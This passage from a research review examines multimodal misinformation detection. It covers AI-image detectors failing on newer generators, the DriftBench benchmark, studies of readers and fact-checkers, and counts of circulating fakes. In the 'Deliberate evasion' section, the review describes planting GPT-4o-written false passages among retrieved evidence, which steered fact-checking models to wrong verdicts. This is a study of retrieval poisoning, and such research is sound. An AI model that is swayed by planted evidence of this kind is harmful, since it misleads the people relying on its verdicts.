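Work on video has made some progress on data but little on retrieval. Shopnil and colleagues mention MDAM3, a 2025 project that covers audio and video as well as text and images. Rothermel and colleagues released VeriTaS in 2026, with claims that come with video, images or text. The dataset comparison in *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* lists VeriTaS as supplying no evidence, so researchers cannot use it alone to test whether a system found the right footage. MMM-Fact includes links to videos, but Xu and Ding used only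 text and pictures in their tests.

The basic difficulty is choosing what to search for. If the flood post were a one-minute clip at 25 frames a second, it would contain 1,500 frames. Searching one frame per second would take 60 queries, and many would return nothing useful because the frames show only brown water. A readable shop sign might be visible for only half a second and fall between the sampled frames. Picking a few frames with distinctive details, such as signs, faces or buildings, would work better, but a system would have to recognise which details are distinctive before the filming location is known.

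Audio is harder in another way. A system can transcribe speech and search for the words, which may find the original interview if someone published a transcript. This search will not find an earlier copy of a recording that nobody transcribed, and a transcript cannot show whether the voice is genuine.

### Evidence in other languages

Reverse image search finds pages in other languages more easily than text search because the query is a picture, but the system still has to read those pages. Abdelnabi and colleagues discarded every page whose title was not in English, so if only a Polish newspaper had published the flood photograph, their system would have found the page and discarded it.

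Text search has to handle evidence in different languages. A system can translate its queries into the languages in which evidence is likely to exist, or use embeddings that place sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their language. M&M-RAG is an attempt at retrieval across English, Chinese and Urdu. Both methods depend on choosing suitable languages, and the picture may again be the best clue. A Polish road sign in the flood photograph would be a good reason to search in Polish, even though the caption is in English and names a British town.

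## Experiments on new image generators, new events and deliberate evasion

Most of the scores reported so far come from tests on the same kind of material as the training data. Detectors in use also encounter material their developers never collected, such as pictures from a generator released last month or rumours about an event that happened this morning. Researchers call the difference between training material and later material distribution shift. A detector learns the traces of its training material and is less accurate on material with different traces. Its original test score does not reflect this drop, because the test items carry the same traces as the training items.

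Many image generators produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it into a picture, which leaves faint regularities between neighbouring pixels. A detector can learn one generator's regularities and recognise nearly all of its pictures. If a newer generator enlarges the grid differently, the regularities change, and the detector may mistake its pictures for photographs.

### New image generators

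Recent tests show much larger losses than the figure of about 15 per cent on diffusion images that Akhtar and colleagues cite from a 2022 study. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected 126,600 pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and the same number of real images on similar subjects. They first ran 15 detectors exactly as published. Accuracy ranged from 38.8 to 55.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Most detectors called nearly everything real, and three caught at most 0.2 per cent of the generated pictures. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because the detectors barely ranked generated pictures above real ones.

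Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5 per cent of the images and tested them on the rest and on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table shows four of the published detectors and Ding and colleagues' own detector, MAFDNet.

| Detector | Generated pictures caught, as published | Accuracy after retraining | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
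|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 9.4 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| NPR (2024) | 5.4 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| AIDE (2025) | 0.1 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| LTD (2026) | 3.7 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
| MAFDNet (2026) | – | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Retraining helped a lot, which means that much of the original failure came from outdated training data. But the retraining set included images from all 26 generators, so the high scores show only that detectors can learn new traces once someone has collected examples. The last two columns are a better guide to how detectors will perform on the next generator. AIDE and LTD, which nearly matched MAFDNet on the benchmark's own test images, did little better than chance on DailyBench, while CNND, a method from 2020, came second on both outside collections.

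The type of error also changed. The published LTD had missed almost every generated picture, but the retrained version labelled about 90 per cent of the real images in DailyBench as generated.

Ding and colleagues re-saved every image in the same compressed format so that detectors could not use the file type as a shortcut. Compression may also have erased some of the traces the published detectors needed, which makes it harder to tell how much of their drop in performance comes from the generators themselves. The test is more realistic, though, because social media platforms also compress pictures.

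The same difficulty affects *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues compressed and slightly blurred their images. They tested four recent detectors on pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2, including receipts, web screenshots and photographs with one edited area. The detectors had scored 90.6 to 98.3 per cent on two older benchmarks, but they scored 57.2 to 82.5 per cent on GPT Image2 and 72.3 to 81.1 per cent on Nano Banana2.

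The 82.5 was LTD's score, which is hard to reconcile with its failure in AIGI-26. The detectors had likely trained on some of the new pictures. Seven of their eight scores on those pictures match the averages in a later comparison, for which Zhang and colleagues split the images into training and test halves. If the detectors had trained on some of the pictures, the test measured how well they adapted to a few hundred examples, and their scores would probably have fallen further on completely unfamiliar pictures.

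A detector that scores well across many benchmarks can still do worse on a newer image generator. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reports that the detector SAFE scored above 95 per cent on three benchmarks and about 50 per cent on three others, while the paper's own detector, GAPL, averaged 90.4 per cent across all six. Eight months later, GAPL scored 75.1 per cent on GPT Image2 in Zhang and colleagues' test of four detectors.

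The release date of a generator is only a rough guide to how hard its pictures are to detect. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free was 98.9 per cent accurate on pictures from the old Stable Diffusion 1.4. On newer generators, its accuracy was 92.9 per cent for Nano Banana Pro, 72.1 per cent for GPT-Image-2 and 60.2 per cent for GPT-Image-1.5. A user who does not know which generator might have made a picture can't tell which of these figures applies, so a result of "no sign of AI" is weak evidence that the picture is a photograph.

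### New events and unfamiliar datasets

Abdali and colleagues argue that most fake news models learn features of particular events and so fail on new ones. A model trained on posts about one election might learn the candidates' names and the pictures that usually went with false stories about them, neither of which would help it detect false stories about a flood.

*Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes one early response, the Event Adversarial Neural Network (EANN). One part of the model extracts features from the text and picture, a second uses them to detect fake news, and a third uses them to predict which event the post is about. Training adjusts the first part to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate, so the model tends to discard features that identify the event. This could also remove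 useful information. For example, old flood pictures probably circulate more often just after a flood, so knowing that a post is about a flood this week is a reason to check its picture.

To test Abdali and colleagues' claim cleanly, researchers would need to train a model on posts about some events and test it on posts about another, keeping the platform and labelling method the same. The closest recent experiments involved training models on one dataset and testing them on another, so the events, platform and labelling method all changed at once. When Sharma and Patil did this with simple classifiers, performance fell by 8 to 36 points.

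Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, tested a larger model on datasets it had not been trained on. They built OmniFake, a collection of 98,592 posts, and trained a detector called UMFDet. On DGM4, a dataset of news items with altered faces and wording, UMFDet had an F1 of 83.2 in the main comparison, apparently after training on DGM4. Without training on the dataset being tested, its F1 was 54.9 on DGM4 and 55.1 on FineFake.

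They also collected 100 fresh news items, the closest these experiments came to testing new events. UMFDet labelled 52 per cent correctly, and two rival detectors 48 and 47 per cent. With so few items, the margin of error is about ten points either way, too wide to rank the detectors reliably. All three were close to guessing if they had to choose between real and fake, but 52 per cent is well above chance if they had to choose among OmniFake's five labels.

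Part of UMFDet's training may have encouraged it to learn patterns specific to its data. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that picture and text match less closely in misinformation made by people than in real posts, and they trained the model to separate the two in such cases. This raised its F1 on OmniFake from 78.0 to 82.2. But all the human-made misinformation in OmniFake comes from r/Fakeddit, where Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues found lower similarity in fake posts. They found the opposite in two COVID-19 datasets. The assumption could therefore lower the model's score on other data, although Li, Zhang and colleagues did not report the outside tests both with and without this step.

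Cardullo, Teglia and Amerini (2025), in *A Parameter-Efficient Three-Branch Architecture for Multimodal Misinformation Detection with Limited Annotations*, report an apparent exception. Their small detector, LADLE-MM, was 83.8 per cent accurate on DGM4, the dataset it was trained on. Without outside evidence, it scored 79.6 per cent on VERITE, which was not used in training. They rank it above systems that use such evidence, including SNIFFER at 72.5 per cent.

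The comparison is doubtful because the rivals were probably tested on a different selection of VERITE, perhaps with a different share of misleading items. Their accuracies are all multiples of a quarter of a point, as they would be in a test of 400 items, but LADLE-MM's 79.6 per cent is not a possible score on 400 items. Two thirds of VERITE is misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would be 66.2 per cent accurate and have an F1 of 79.7 on that label, not far below LADLE-MM's reported 83.5. LADLE-MM's accuracy is still 13 points higher than that model's would be, which is decent evidence that some of what it learned carried over.

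The cross-dataset results are what one would expect if Abdali and colleagues were right, but they would look much the same if the models had learned patterns specific to a platform or labelling method. The practical consequence is similar either way, because a new event usually brings new sources.

### DriftBench: reworded captions and regenerated pictures

*Drifting Away from Truth* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriftBench, which changes one thing at a time and so can show more clearly what causes a loss in performance. The benchmark starts with 2,000 genuine pairs of news photographs and captions and 2,000 mismatched ones from NewsCLIPpings. GPT-4o reworded captions without changing their meaning, and the image model FLUX.1 Redux produced new versions of the photographs with the same content. For some of the fakes, GPT-4o instead rewrote the caption into a false story, and another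 version of FLUX.1 generated a picture to match. The originals and their variants total 16,000 items. Three graduate students checked 160 variants of genuine items and judged that 98.6 per cent kept the original meaning.

The researchers tested three general vision-language models and three specialised systems, all with evidence from the web. The table shows their accuracy on the original items, on the same items with regenerated pictures, and on the regenerated items with false evidence added.

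| System | Original | Regenerated picture | Regenerated picture and false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 64.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7 | 63.7 | 37.2 |
| CMIE | 90.9 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 | 68.9 | 41.9 |

Every system lost at least ten points when the pictures were regenerated, and F1 fell by 14.8 points on average. Rewording had much less effect. For five of the six systems, it changed the share of genuine stories they recognised by less than two points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

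Most of the new errors were false alarms. GPT-4o-mini recognised 75.6 per cent of the genuine stories with their original photographs, but only 35.7 per cent with regenerated pictures. DriftBench labels a true caption with an AI-made version of the news photograph "real" because the meaning is the same. An editor would probably object to a generated picture of firefighters who never existed, even with an accurate caption. A model that called such an item fake may have correctly detected that the picture was generated, so the fall in accuracy may overstate how badly the models judged the news.

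That objection does not apply to the results for wholly invented stories. When both the caption and the picture were fabricated, CMIE caught 23.1 per cent, SNIFFER 17.9 and LEMMA 25.5, although each caught more than three quarters of the original mismatched pairs in the same set of results. The three general models did better on the invented stories, catching between 45.7 and 75.5 per cent. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that a picture generated from a false story fits the story so well that the match misleads a system. This agrees with MUSE's failure on miscaptioned pictures, where a close match hid a false caption.

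Li, Wu and colleagues did not run the systems without the retrieved evidence, so it is harder to tell whether the evidence helped. Accuracy generally fell as that evidence moved further from the original story. A regenerated picture has no earlier copy on the web, so a search by image may return loosely related pages or nothing, and a system can mistake the lack of support for a sign of fakery. In the researchers' error analysis, errors on genuine items came more often from misreading the picture and text, while errors on fake items came more often from the evidence.

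### Deliberate evasion

Deliberate evasion differs from ordinary distribution shift because someone is trying to defeat the detector. That person can look for the cases it handles worst, so the detector's average score overstates how well it will do against them.

DriftBench directly tests one form of deliberate evasion, false material in the evidence a system reads. GPT-4o wrote passages that supported or contradicted the captions, and the researchers placed them among the search results. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points on average, on top of the loss from the regenerated pictures. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-VL and LEMMA fell below 50 per cent, which means the false passages had steered them towards wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 3.3 per cent of the genuine stories.

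SNIFFER lost 3.2 points, CMIE 5.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.7. Li, Wu and colleagues say specialised systems such as CMIE and LEMMA are more stable because they filter and interpret evidence, but LEMMA lost 27 points, more than any other system. The main text's table for this test repeats the figures for regenerated pictures, so the discussion there seems to be based on the wrong numbers. The correct results are in the appendix, and they show no simple pattern in which kind of system resists better.

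The test was severe because the researchers put the false passages straight into the evidence, whether or not a search would have found them. It measures the damage once false evidence is present, and a real system's loss would also depend on how often its search returned such material. The researchers did not test a defence designed for this problem. Checking who published a passage and when would be a sensible one to try, although search dates can be unreliable, as noted earlier.

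### Deepfake detectors inside a fact-checking system

Some fact-checking systems run a deepfake detector on the picture and pass its result to the model that gives the verdict. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps. In its system, a vision-language model collects evidence about the text and the picture with tools such as web search. Two agents, one sceptical and one supportive, then argue over the evidence, and a third gives the verdict. The researchers ran the system with and without a detector's verdict and confidence score among the evidence.

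| System | F1 on MMFakeBench | F1 on DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors alone | 0.25–0.53 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Fact-checking with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking without a detector | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Adding the detector made the results worse on both datasets. In one case, the picture contained a realistic swapped face that the detector classified as real with high confidence. The system stopped examining the picture, found sources that confirmed the caption, and accepted the pair. Even a perfect detector could mislead a system in this way, because it would correctly classify the flood photograph as genuine, and a system that took this as support for the post would be more likely to accept it.

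The reverse problem is a generated picture that illustrates a true story. Sagar and colleagues designed their system on the principle that a claim cannot be real if either its text or its picture is confidently judged fake, but DriftBench labels a true story with a generated picture "real". A system that followed one rule would lose points on a benchmark that used the other, however well it examined the picture. Akhtar and colleagues proposed separate answers for manipulation and truth, which would avoid forcing both into one label.

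The experiment does not show that checking for manipulation is useless, because the version without a detector could still ask a vision-language model to look for signs of editing. The detectors were also weak on current pictures. Two of the five, GRAMNet and NPR, caught 11.9 and 5.4 per cent of the generated pictures in AIGI-26 as published. A better detector might help, and in one of Sagar and colleagues' examples a detector correctly flagged a fake picture of a giraffe.

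The scores for the detectors alone need particular caution. On MMFakeBench, one detector has an accuracy of 0.79 and a recall of 0.53. These figures cannot both be right if about 70 per cent of the items are misinformation, as in the full benchmark. The researchers may have scored the detectors on different labels. The comparison between the two fact-checking versions is more informative because only the detector's input changed.

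### From controlled tests to real use

Experiments with controlled shifts are good at identifying why performance falls. DriftBench changed the pictures but kept the captions, so the fall must come from the regenerated pictures and the evidence retrieved for them. Such experiments are much worse at predicting how much performance would fall in use, where topics, platforms, compression and generators all change together. The effect on a platform would also depend on how many of the posts it checks contain generated pictures, which requires counts of circulating posts.

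The ranking of detectors does not carry over reliably either, as the results for AIDE and LTD on DailyBench show. A developer who wants to estimate how well a detector will work on next year's pictures could leave the newest generators out of training, test on those, and repeat the test whenever a new one appears. The estimate would still be too optimistic if the next generator differed more from its predecessors than the last one did.

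Akhtar and colleagues suggested searching for the original of a manipulated picture, which works only if an original exists and someone has published it. A search could find the 2014 story behind the flood post regardless of which generators people were using in 2022, but there would be no such story if a generator had made the picture. All six systems in DriftBench had evidence from the web and still lost at least ten points. Watermarks can identify some generated pictures without a search, but only if the generator adds them.

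Results on DGM4 suggest that web search and trained detectors suit different cases. Sagar and colleagues' system, which could search the web, was 55 per cent accurate on the dataset. LADLE-MM, which had trained on DGM4 and could not search, was 83.8 per cent accurate. The two tests may have used different parts of the dataset, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 points. Many of DGM4's fakes are small changes to a face or a few words, and there may be no web page that exposes them. A detector that has trained on fakes made with the same editing tools can spot the changes. Without that training, UMFDet had an F1 of 0.549 on DGM4, almost the same as the 0.55 of Sagar and colleagues' system.

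## Studies of readers and fact-checkers

Tests of software can't show how misinformation affects the people who see it. Akhtar and colleagues argue that pictures matter because claims with pictures seem more credible, and posts with pictures spread faster and attract more engagement. The studies of people they cite mostly support weaker versions of these points.

### Do pictures make claims more believable?

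"Photo truthiness" is the tendency to judge a claim true more often when a related picture appears beside it, even if the picture provides no evidence for the claim. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* gives the example of a claim about the liquid in a thermometer shown beside a photograph that does not show what the liquid is.

Newman and others showed in 2012 that photographs can make people more likely to judge a claim true, in four experiments with 48 to 92 students each. In the first two, students saw celebrities' names, half of them with a photograph of the person at work, and had about three seconds to judge a claim. One group judged "This famous person is alive" and another "This famous person is dead". Both groups answered "true" more often when there was a photograph, mainly for celebrities they did not know well. In a later experiment, a short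 written description worked about as well as a photograph, so the effect probably does not come from a special trust in photographs. Extra detail of either kind may make a claim easier to imagine. Pictures accounted for between 5 and 19 per cent of the variation in answers that the other factors did not explain.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) reports that pictures have a small average effect on truth ratings across later studies, raising them by 0.23 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with a picture would be higher than about 59 per cent of the ratings without one, compared with 50 per cent if pictures had no effect. The paper also reports that the picture has to relate to the claim, that the same people have to see some claims with pictures and some without, and that one study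 found the effect for positive claims but not negative ones. An ordinary social media feed mixes claims with and without pictures, but a lot of misinformation is negative.

Nadarevic and colleagues found no effect of pictures in their own experiments, but they had planned their samples to reliably detect effects about twice the size of the average truthiness effect, so they could have missed a small one. In the first experiment, 87 students at the University of Oslo rated 60 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Source and repetition had strong effects. Students gave higher ratings to statements from expert sources and to statements they had already seen. The flood post might therefore gain more credibility from an official-looking account, or from appearing twice in a feed, than from its photograph.

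Gagliardi, Caserotti and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive traits modulate the effects of images and familiarity*, found truthiness, the tendency to believe a claim more when it comes with a picture, among 300 Italian university students who judged 40 news items, half of them fake. Pictures made a larger difference for students who did better on a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers, so careful thinking does not seem to protect people from the effect.

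### False posts with pictures

Decorative pictures are a poor substitute for the flood photograph, which a reader would take as evidence. *A picture paints a thousand lies?* (Hameleers, Powell and colleagues, 2020) came closer to that case by showing 1,404 people in the United States false tweets about school shootings or refugees, with or without a picture. Participants found the tweets with pictures only slightly more credible.

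Whether the tweets appeared to come from CNN or an ordinary citizen made no difference to their credibility, according to *Research summary* (Ganapini, 2020). This seems to conflict with the strong source effects in the Oslo study. The results may differ because the Oslo study compared expert institutions with people unconnected to the subject, while many Americans may not consider CNN more reliable than a stranger. PolitiFact fact-checks did reduce belief in the false tweets, especially among people whose political views matched the tweets.

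Later experiments from the same Amsterdam research school mostly found that richer media had no extra effect. *The Alternative Truth Kept Hidden From Us* (2023) reports that out-of-context pictures did not make climate disinformation more effective among 1,008 people in the United States and India. This result is the most relevant to the flood post and goes against the surveys' assumption. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 people, in which edited videos were no more credible than false text or still images, though the videos could mislead people when other users appeared to endorse them.

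Credibility ratings may not capture all the harm that misleading videos do. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 people either a deepfake, a crudely edited video or an out-of-context video of the same politician with the same false message. Participants rated the deepfake and the edited video low in credibility, yet both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also damaged their view of the politician.

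In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real photographs. Participants barely distinguished them, rating their belief at an average of 4.14 out of 10 for the false headlines and 4.81 for the true ones. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point a participant gave its picture for realism, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point for strength of evidence. This does not show that pictures cause belief, because every headline had one and people who already found a headline plausible may have rated its picture as better evidence.

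Telling participants which headlines were false lowered average belief in those headlines to 2.13, and the realism of the picture made no difference to this result. A correction in a feed would probably lower belief less, because participants in the study had just read the label "this headline is FALSE" and the researchers had asked them to use it.

### Do pictures make posts spread?

On engagement, Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Li and Xie, who summarise it in *Using Images to Increase Social Media Engagement* (2021). The study used two large sets of tweets, about air travel and sport utility vehicles, and one set of Instagram posts. Including a picture increased retweets by 119 per cent for air travel and 213 per cent for the vehicles, and likes by 87 and 151 per cent respectively. The comparison accounted for the fact that users choose which tweets to illustrate.

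This is good evidence that pictures attract attention to brand-related tweets, but weak evidence about misinformation. The study did not compare true and false posts, and both can benefit from a picture. It also measured engagement rather than how fast posts spread. On Twitter, pictures that suited the text brought more engagement, so people who want attention have a reason to choose the well-matched pictures that consistency checks miss. Professional photographs also did better than amateur ones and screenshots, and someone who reuses a news photograph gets that advantage.

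### Explaining a verdict

Most multimodal work on justifications up to 2023 marked parts of the post rather than writing an explanation or highlighting the decisive evidence. Some systems represented people, places and objects as a network and marked conflicting links. Others used attention to shade the suspicious region of an image. Neither method would explain the verdict on the flood post well, because no region of the photograph is wrong.

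MOCHEG's reference explanations come from published fact-checks, which a system checking a new claim would not have. They are also a poor standard for scoring. If the journalist's explanation of the flood post was "the photographer told us she took it in 2014", a system could give an equally good reason, such as a dated copy on a news site, and score badly because its wording differed. To match the reference, it would have to claim falsely that it had spoken to the photographer.

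The plain-language explanations that Akhtar and colleagues found missing in 2023 are now routine. AgentFact writes one alongside each verdict, and the question-and-answer records from the AVerImaTeC competition let a reader examine each step. The harder problem is whether an explanation reflects the system's actual reasons. A system might flag the flood post because its caption resembles those of fakes in the system's training data, then correctly cite the 2014 story in its explanation. The explanation would be accurate and useful, but misleading about how the system would judge the next post.

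DiFaR (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o analyse a post in five ways: its sentiment, its propaganda techniques, the objects in the picture, a description of the picture, and the match between picture and text. After each analysis, GPT-4o judges whether the post is true and explains why. A separate detector then uses these explanations and the post to give the verdict.

Two filters first remove weak sentences, and each keeps the better-scoring half. The relevance filter measures how similar a sentence is to the post. The factuality filter compares the sentence r with several Wikipedia documents d and takes the best match:

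factuality(r) = the highest value, over all d, of ½ × (support(r, d) + summary(r, d))

Support measures how strongly the document backs the sentence, and summary measures how well the sentence summarises the document. In an invented example, "floods often damage shops" might score 0.8 and 0.6 against an article on floods, for a factuality of 0.7. "The cars in the picture have number plates from another part of the country" might score only 0.2 and 0.1, for a factuality of 0.15, because Wikipedia has no article about these cars. The filter would then keep the first sentence, which is commonplace, and delete the second, which is the only one that helps to expose the post.

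On average, though, the filters improved detection. The table shows F1 on FineFake for three detectors, alone and with GPT-4o's explanations.

| Detector | Alone | With unfiltered explanations | With filtered explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.7 | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| CAFE | 76.2 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| COOLANT | 76.2 | 78.9 | 81.2 |

Three misinformation experts compared pairs of explanations and chose the one that would help them more in checking the news item. They clearly preferred DiFaR's unfiltered explanations to those from a single analysis and those from another system. After filtering, this preference shrank and sometimes disappeared. Wan and colleagues suspect that deleting sentences made the text less fluent and coherent. The experts agreed only moderately (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the size of the preference is uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason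 not to assume that explanations useful to software are also useful to people.

None of these tests measures faithfulness. The detector averages the numerical representations of all the sentences, so no one can see directly which sentence decided the verdict. Keeping only the explanations from the two picture analyses lowered F1 by less than one point on all four datasets, which suggests that the detector did not depend on most of the reasons a reader would see. A direct test would remove or reverse one stated reason at a time and record whether the verdict changed. If DiFaR still classified the flood post as fake with every sentence about the number plates deleted, its verdict did not depend on those sentences.

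Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that systems could explain verdicts with generated infographics or video clips. A series of experiments published in 2025 found that decorative pictures, with or without a red cross or green tick, did not make written corrections more effective. An infographic that shows the reason for a verdict, such as a timeline that places the photograph in 2014 and the flood in 2022, might do better.

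### What fact-checkers need from tools

In Silverman's 2013 account of verification, on which Akhtar and colleagues rely, fact-checkers often use the text around a video to look for evidence, because they can't easily search for the video itself. They also use written justifications to express doubt.

This fits the surveys' calls for better evidence retrieval and written explanations. It gives much less support to the older priority of improving how systems fuse text and image, which would not tell a journalist where a photograph came from. Systems also need to express doubt, and current ones do this badly, as the AVerImaTeC results for "not enough evidence" claims showed.

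Silverman described what journalists did in 2013, before vision-language models existed. This is only indirect evidence of what they would want from software today. Interviews in which fact-checkers work through a current system's output would be better evidence. Expert ratings like those in the DiFaR study are only a partial substitute, because a researcher comparing two texts may value different things from a journalist with an hour to publish.

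Fact-checkers may also benefit from help choosing what to check. Guo, Zhong and Hu propose software that finds realistic pictures that seem to give strong evidence for the text beside them, so that people can review those posts first. They reason that because corrections worked equally well for persuasive and unpersuasive pictures, checking the persuasive ones prevents more false belief per article. The flood post would rank high, but so would a genuine photograph of the 2022 flood, so fact-checkers could use the ranking only to decide what to check first.

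### Misleading without being false

True statements can also mislead, and *From fact verification to understanding misleadingness* gives this as a reason to study readers. It argues that misinformation spreads partly because it stirs strong emotions and moral feelings and is only loosely connected to its context, none of which fact-checking would measure. Consistent with this, Hameleers reports experimental results in *Covid-19 disinformation* showing that disinformation about COVID-19 was most credible when it stayed close to the facts.

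Satire can be false without being meant to deceive. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents S-HArM, a dataset for testing whether software can tell the difference. It has 9,576 real posts with pictures that are probably AI-generated, divided equally into humour or satire, art, and misinformation. One example of misinformation is a generated picture of an "ancient stone in Antarctica", captioned with a question about why nobody is talking about it. The picture alone could be fantasy art, but the caption turns it into a conspiracy theory.

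They trained classifiers on pictures they had generated and tested the classifiers on the real posts. The best classifier was 71.6 per cent accurate, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. A text-only version was 65.4 per cent accurate. The table shows the best classifier's accuracy by label, on generated pictures like those in training and on real posts from the two platforms.

| Label | Generated pictures | Real posts, Twitter | Real posts, Reddit |
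|---|---|---|---|
| Humour or satire | 94.6 | 13.6 | 69.6 |
| Art | 99.5 | 72.7 | 61.4 |
| Misinformation | 95.8 | 85.6 | – |

The classifier did very poorly on satire from Twitter. All the misinformation in the training data came from Twitter, but only 13 per cent of the humour and none of the art did. The classifier could therefore have learned to treat posts that read like tweets as probable misinformation, much as the early classifier for Fauxtography probably learned to recognise Reuters. It must have learned something else too, since it recognised most of the art on Twitter.

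The labels are also weaker evidence of intent than they seem. For Twitter, Skoularikis and colleagues took the humour and misinformation labels from Community Notes, in which other users mark a post as misleading or satirical. These labels reflect how readers understood a post, which may differ from what its author meant. The humour label includes posts that users marked as misleading satire, the kind that some people might believe. A moderator who used this classifier to give satire a lower priority could therefore let through the satire that does the most harm.

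The instructions also mattered. Llama 3.2 Vision, a general model with no training on the task, was 50.1 per cent accurate. Telling it to choose "misinformation" whenever it was unsure between that and satire raised its accuracy to 62.3 per cent. The added sentence set a policy for doubtful cases, which a platform would have to choose for itself, without teaching the model anything about humour.

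One argument for sticking to checkable facts is that two people can check when a photograph first appeared and get the same answer, but they may disagree about an author's intent or a post's emotional effect. A platform that acted against posts because they misled some readers would also have to decide whose reading counts, and it might suppress jokes and fair criticism.

Fact-checking can cover more misleading posts than it first appears to if the system extracts what a post implies. Evidence can settle the implied claim in the flood post and the claim in the "vaccines do this" post that a vaccine caused the death. Posts that merely exaggerate are harder to check because readers may interpret them differently.

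For those, researchers could measure what people come to believe, as Weikmann and colleagues did. One group would read a true caption about the 2022 flood, and another would read the same caption with the 2014 photograph. Both would then answer a factual question, such as how deep the water was. If 15 of 100 people in the first group and 50 of 100 in the second thought the water had covered the cars, when it had only reached the kerb, the photograph would have misled about 35 people in every 100. This method still examines how readers interpret what they see, but it has a correct answer to compare their interpretations with.

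## Counts of misinformation in circulation

A tool that catches one kind of misinformation is more useful if that kind is common, so it matters whether the tasks researchers study match what people see online. Nobody has a complete list of misleading posts, so researchers count those already flagged, usually by professional fact-checkers or users of the social network X.

### How much of it involves media

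Akhtar and colleagues found that about 29 per cent of 9,255 fact-checked claims contained or needed an image, video or audio clip. A text-only system could not check these roughly 2,650 claims, seven in ten of which involved images.

Dufour and colleagues used the same kind of source, published fact-checks tagged so that search engines can find them, but got a very different result. They concluded that about 80 per cent of false claims relied on media. By late 2023, video appeared in more than 60 per cent of those. That is nearly half of all the false claims, compared with 8 per cent in the other count.

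Definitions probably explain part of the gap. Dufour and colleagues counted a false statement printed on a picture as media-based, although anyone can type it out and check it as text. They also dropped fact-checks that did not find a claim false or misleading, which may have removed many ordinary political statements. Video overtook images only in 2022, so the claims that Akhtar and colleagues labelled may be mostly older. These differences probably do not explain the whole gap, and neither figure is a safe estimate of how much misinformation is multimodal.

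### Out-of-context, edited and AI-generated images

The *AMMeBa* study is the largest count of how images mislead. Over two years, 83 trained raters in India and the United States reviewed 135,838 English-language fact-checks, most published after 2016, from 166 websites. The raters treated each fact-check as true rather than judging the claim themselves. They recorded whether the claim depended on media. If the fact-check linked to a working copy of the original post and the post had an image, they also recorded how the image misled.

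Dufour and colleagues found the same order for the whole period with enough data. Out-of-context images were the most common kind and still made up a majority when the count ended in November 2023. Images that mainly carry a false statement as text were second, and edited or generated images were third. This order matches the effort involved, since a false caption requires no editing. About 40 per cent of the out-of-context images did not fit any of the sub-types for wrong date, place, identity or circumstances, including some that misstated who had made the picture.

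AI-generated images were a tiny share of edited and generated images until spring 2023, years after the press began to warn about deepfakes. By November they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. Dufour and colleagues measured attention with a "Hype Index", the average number of fact-checks per image. It rose sharply for AI images in early 2023, when many organisations debunked the same generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, and soon fell back to about the level for other edits. Repeated debunking cannot explain the growing share of AI images, because the shares count each image once, but fact-checkers may still have been looking harder for AI images than before.

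There is also an error in the other direction. The raters recorded AI use only if the fact-check mentioned it, so they left out some pictures that looked generated.

### What X users flag

Borenstein and colleagues instead used X's Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts and other users rate whether the corrections help. They collected 26,979 posts with images in seven languages, dated from January 2021 to January 2026, and left out those whose notes had been rated unhelpful.

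The researchers based their categories on about a dozen earlier schemes. They joined categories that differed only in name, such as "deepfake" and "AI-generated", merged those that were hard to tell apart, and revised the result as they tried it on real posts. They dropped a category for mirrored pictures because it hardly ever occurred, and added new ones for posts that fitted nowhere. For example, one post used a map to warn of a major earthquake in southern California within 70 hours. The map might be neither edited nor out of context, but nobody can predict earthquakes that precisely, so the researchers added a category for scientific errors and conspiracies. The finished scheme has 25 mechanisms. Two researchers tested it on 100 posts, and one used "other mechanism" for only one post and the other for three.

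The vision-language model Qwen3.5 27B then labelled the posts in six steps, covering the type of image, the emotion it was meant to evoke, whether the post was misinformation or something else such as an advert, its topic, the image's relation to the text, and the mechanism by which the image misled. In the last step, the model labelled images that did not help to mislead as "decorative". It gave the others a main mechanism and, for most mechanisms, a sub-type.

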